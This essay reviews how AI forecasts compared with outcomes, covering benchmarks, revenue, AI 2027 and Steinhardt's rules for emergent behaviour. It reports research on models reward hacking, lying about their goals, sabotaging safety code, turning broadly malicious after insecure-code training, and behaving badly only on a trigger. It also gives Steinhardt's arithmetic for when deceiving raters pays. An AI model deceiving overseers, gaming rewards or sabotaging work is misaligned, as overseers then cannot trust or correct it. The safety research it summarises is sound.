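The forecasters overestimated how well models would score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the scores down, because earlier checks had suggested errors in only 5 to 10 per cent of them. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 makes it more plausible that they did, and that the forecasters judged the models' abilities correctly. OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly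 might still have scored only about 84 per cent.

Revenue was a bigger surprise. The starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so extending the old trend would have produced too low a forecast.

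The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median answers were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. A standard grade for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened:

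( 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70² ) / 3 ≈ 0.26

A lower score is better, and answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The median forecaster did no better than that on these three questions, though three are too few to judge anyone.

### An expert panel that guessed low

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of a standing panel of scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Almost as soon as the survey had closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems, matching the forecast for 2030.

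The benchmark's problems change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower, although its forecasting question can no longer resolve below 33 per cent. A reader who commented on the article added that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

The median forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two of the 15 problems. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in twenty. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it becomes more likely when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The institute also found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

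A median also hides a great deal of disagreement, so anyone planning around expert forecasts has to decide which experts to believe. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

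### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. Overall, it put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

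That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded numbers concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The figure was calculated by averaging within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent.

It can also be unclear what the forecast was. The scenario's graph of the length of programming task that AI systems would be able to complete contained an error. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace that the scenario's model gave without the error.

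Other predictions were easier to grade. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. For 2026, the scenario predicts $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and its authors planned to keep tracking both measures that year.

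The AI Futures Project judges most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. It had written that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, that assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users, and that programming agents would begin to change programming. These predictions were useful as a general guide, but some of the scenario's wording was loose enough to fit several outcomes. One reader had taken "frequently updated" models to mean daily or weekly updates, and complained that the scenario gave no interval.

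Predictions about how models would behave were even harder to grade. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would no longer happen unless users provoked them. In 2025 a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, partly because users had encouraged it, and *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* left open whether this counted. A commenter replying on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

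Another comment there describes an older forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive, which went wrong because of a single input. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30 per cent a year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. She had said she was least sure of this input.

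Longer records give a rough idea of how often such predictions come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48 per cent success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because forecasters can raise it by making safer predictions.

### Steinhardt's method for predicting new behaviour

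In early 2023 Jacob Steinhardt proposed two rules for predicting which behaviours would emerge in larger models. Researchers could already predict from scaling laws that a larger model would have a lower loss, which is its average error in training. Steinhardt's first rule is that if an ability would help to lower a model's loss and current models lack it, a later model will probably acquire it.

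The rule fits several abilities that people already knew about. A model that can do arithmetic, for example, makes fewer mistakes when predicting text that contains sums. The rule fits less well with step-by-step reasoning, which made small models worse and helped only large ones.

Steinhardt's second rule covers such cases. A simple strategy often works best for a small model, but a more complicated one works better as models and datasets grow. For example, a small model makes too many mistakes in a long chain of reasoning, so it does better to answer at once. A forecaster can apply the rule by looking for a complicated strategy that currently does worse than a simple one but would do better if the model carried it out more reliably.

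Using these rules, Steinhardt predicted two unwelcome behaviours. One was deception, misleading a human supervisor instead of doing the task because this earns at least as much reward. The other was optimisation, choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. He thought it more likely than not that both would lead to reward hacking in future models, scoring well in ways their designers had not intended.

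He also explained why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose that human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer that they fail to notice 6.5, and one that they catch 1. If the model gets away with deception with probability *p*, deceiving pays when

6.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 6

which works out at *p* > 0.91. A model that would succeed 90 per cent of the time has no reason to try, and one that would succeed 92 per cent of the time has a reason to try every time. Since the chance of success differs from question to question, Steinhardt expected a steep rise rather than a single jump. People who watched only for failed attempts at blatant deception would get little warning.

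### How those predictions have held up

Some of the best evidence on deception comes from an Anthropic experiment that Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, described in a 2026 interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on programming tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in writing that its real goal was reward and that people would not like this, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers let it work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the research.

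Steinhardt therefore named the right behaviours years in advance. But he had expected deception to lead to reward hacking, whereas in this experiment the model first learned to exploit the tasks and then became deceptive, although nobody had rewarded it for lying about its goals. The researchers had chosen to include tasks that allowed cheating, so the experiment shows that deception can follow reward hacking, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

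The prediction that models would avoid blatant deception until they were good at it has been less accurate. Evans told Qureshi that current models are not very strategic and often write down their plans to deceive where anyone can read them. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, which applies only if people punish the deception they catch. Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no incentive to hide its written reasoning.

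Steinhardt's prediction about optimisation is easier to confirm but less impressive. By 2026, agents were carrying out long programming projects with many possible actions, which is roughly what he had in mind. But companies had been trying to build such agents, so anyone who expected them to succeed could have made the same prediction. Neither prediction covered the kind of coordination that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

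Steinhardt gave no dates and few probabilities, and he already had mild examples of deception, such as chatbots that agreed with whatever their users believed. His rules also require somebody to think of the behaviour first. In hide-and-seek, a forecaster who had thought of box surfing could have used the first rule to judge it likely, because surfing raises the seekers' reward, but the rule would not have helped them come up with the idea.

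### A survey taken before the result was public

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis.

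In an interview with Evans, Filan (2025) said that the model gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time on questions the team had fixed beforehand, and 20 per cent of the time on selected questions that brought out the effect. The original model almost never did so in thousands of answers. The effect almost disappeared when the team used secure code instead. It also largely disappeared when the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

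The team found this by accident. In an earlier project they had trained a model to write insecure code and asked it, among other things, to rate its own alignment. The model gave itself a low score, and Betley wondered whether the score was accurate.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. According to Evans's description, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, these researchers read a long list of possible results, with the real ones hidden among other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a paper from 2026, calls this a pre-registered survey of experts that failed to predict the result. Evans, who called it "a little survey" in 2026, describes the ratings without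 giving figures, so it is hard to say how strong the consensus was.

Even so, this is better evidence of unpredictability than anything in the hide-and-seek papers. The researchers thought the result unlikely even though it was on a list they were shown and they didn't have to think of it themselves. They also rated it before it was announced, whereas many people claimed only afterwards to have expected it. Colin Fraser, one of the few who had made a related prediction, had said only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, and he admitted he was surprised.

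The survey doesn't show that the result was unpredictable, because the researchers only rated a list, which takes minutes. They weren't asked to spend a month on theory or to run a small experiment. Evans told Filan that the effect wasn't that hard to discover and may already have been present in the original GPT-4, which was two years old by then.

Researchers have since proposed an explanation. A model can fit the insecure code by learning a narrow habit (bad code, good behaviour otherwise) or by making its whole character more malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow habit, but that the general change is more stable and more efficient. Evans adds that a character who is malicious only when writing Python would be very unusual in the text that models learn from. Forecasters could not have used Steinhardt's first rule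 to predict which solution a model would learn, because both lower the loss.

Emergent misalignment can now be predicted to some extent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity in response to test questions before the harmful training, and from this could predict how badly aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. As with the single-goal robot arm, researchers learned to forecast details within about a year of a discovery that had surprised them, but by then they knew which behaviour to measure.

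### Numbers against kinds of behaviour

| Target of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Five benchmarks for the end of 2025 | Two almost exact, three wrong by 7 to 20 points |
| Kind of strategy | Deception and optimisation (Steinhardt) | Both have appeared |
| Kind of strategy | Broad misalignment after narrow training (survey) | Appeared, though researchers had rated it highly surprising |
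| Exact strategy | No blatant deception until it nearly always works (Steinhardt) | Doubtful, since some models write their plans down |
| Timing | *AI 2027*'s schedule | About 65 per cent of the predicted pace |
| End point | Superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | Not yet due |

Forecasters have done better on benchmark scores than on anything else in the table, but scores are easier to predict because they have a starting value, a trend and usually a maximum, and the question specifies what to predict. Even so, some people in the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that the test's designers thought possible. For kinds of behaviour, there are only two predictions from one person and one small survey, which is far too little evidence for a success rate. Most claims about the end point are still open. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades a well-known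 2024 essay, leaves the essay's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 undecided.

Forecasters can also get the numbers right and still misjudge how people will act. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives the example of people who predicted the spread of Covid but assumed that everyone would keep eating in restaurants as hospitals filled up. It suggests that something similar happened with AI. People argued for years about whether an advanced system could escape from a sealed computer, and overlooked the possibility that companies would connect their systems to the internet for profit. It recommends writing out a scenario in detail and checking whether the people in it behave believably.

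Kaj Sotala replied that he had described those commercial incentives in print in 2015 and 2018. Another reader, who owned the 2018 book, complained that Sotala had hidden the argument in chapter 22. People who say that nobody predicted something may only mean that they never came across the prediction.

### Testing for surprises or fixing thresholds

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and that developers may not notice them until after release. They concluded that developers should assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. On this view, such checks make poor forecasts matter less.

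Testing models only before release may be too late, so there is good reason to test them during training as well. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, to measure how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. Evans told Qureshi that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have unintended malicious tendencies of their own. Anthropic never planned to release these models, but it was already using them to help develop others.

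Tests can also miss misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. Evans pointed out to Filan that ordinary training could have a similar effect. If a company mixes harmful programming examples with well-behaved conversation, the model may misbehave only when it writes code, but most alignment tests consist of conversation. Tests can miss rare behaviour too. If a model sabotages its task 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that no sabotage will occur in a test of 20 tasks.

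Other people prefer to rely on trends and thresholds. A company decides which abilities would be dangerous, and what it will do when a model has them, before it has a valuable product to lose. OpenAI's ratings work roughly like this, with levels from low to critical for each type of risk. Forecasts of benchmark scores can then help the company prepare in time. The Cybench result suggests leaving a wide margin, since a company that had planned its cybersecurity around the median forecast would have faced much more capable models than it expected.

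Thresholds have two weaknesses that better forecasting would not fix. First, a company can change them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, which left the AI Digest's question about persuasion unanswered. Second, a company cannot set a threshold for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. Before 2025, for example, no company would have thought to limit how often a model praised Hitler after being trained to write bad code.

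The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds problems with both approaches. It says new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, which is the argument for testing, but it also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which tie precautions to thresholds, and that most such measures remain voluntary.

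Each approach can partly make up for the other's gaps. Thresholds suit dangers that people have already named and can measure, such as help with hacking. For other dangers, developers need tests that go well beyond what they trained the model to do. Betley and Evans's discovery, for example, came from asking a programming model how well aligned it was, a question that seemed irrelevant to its training.
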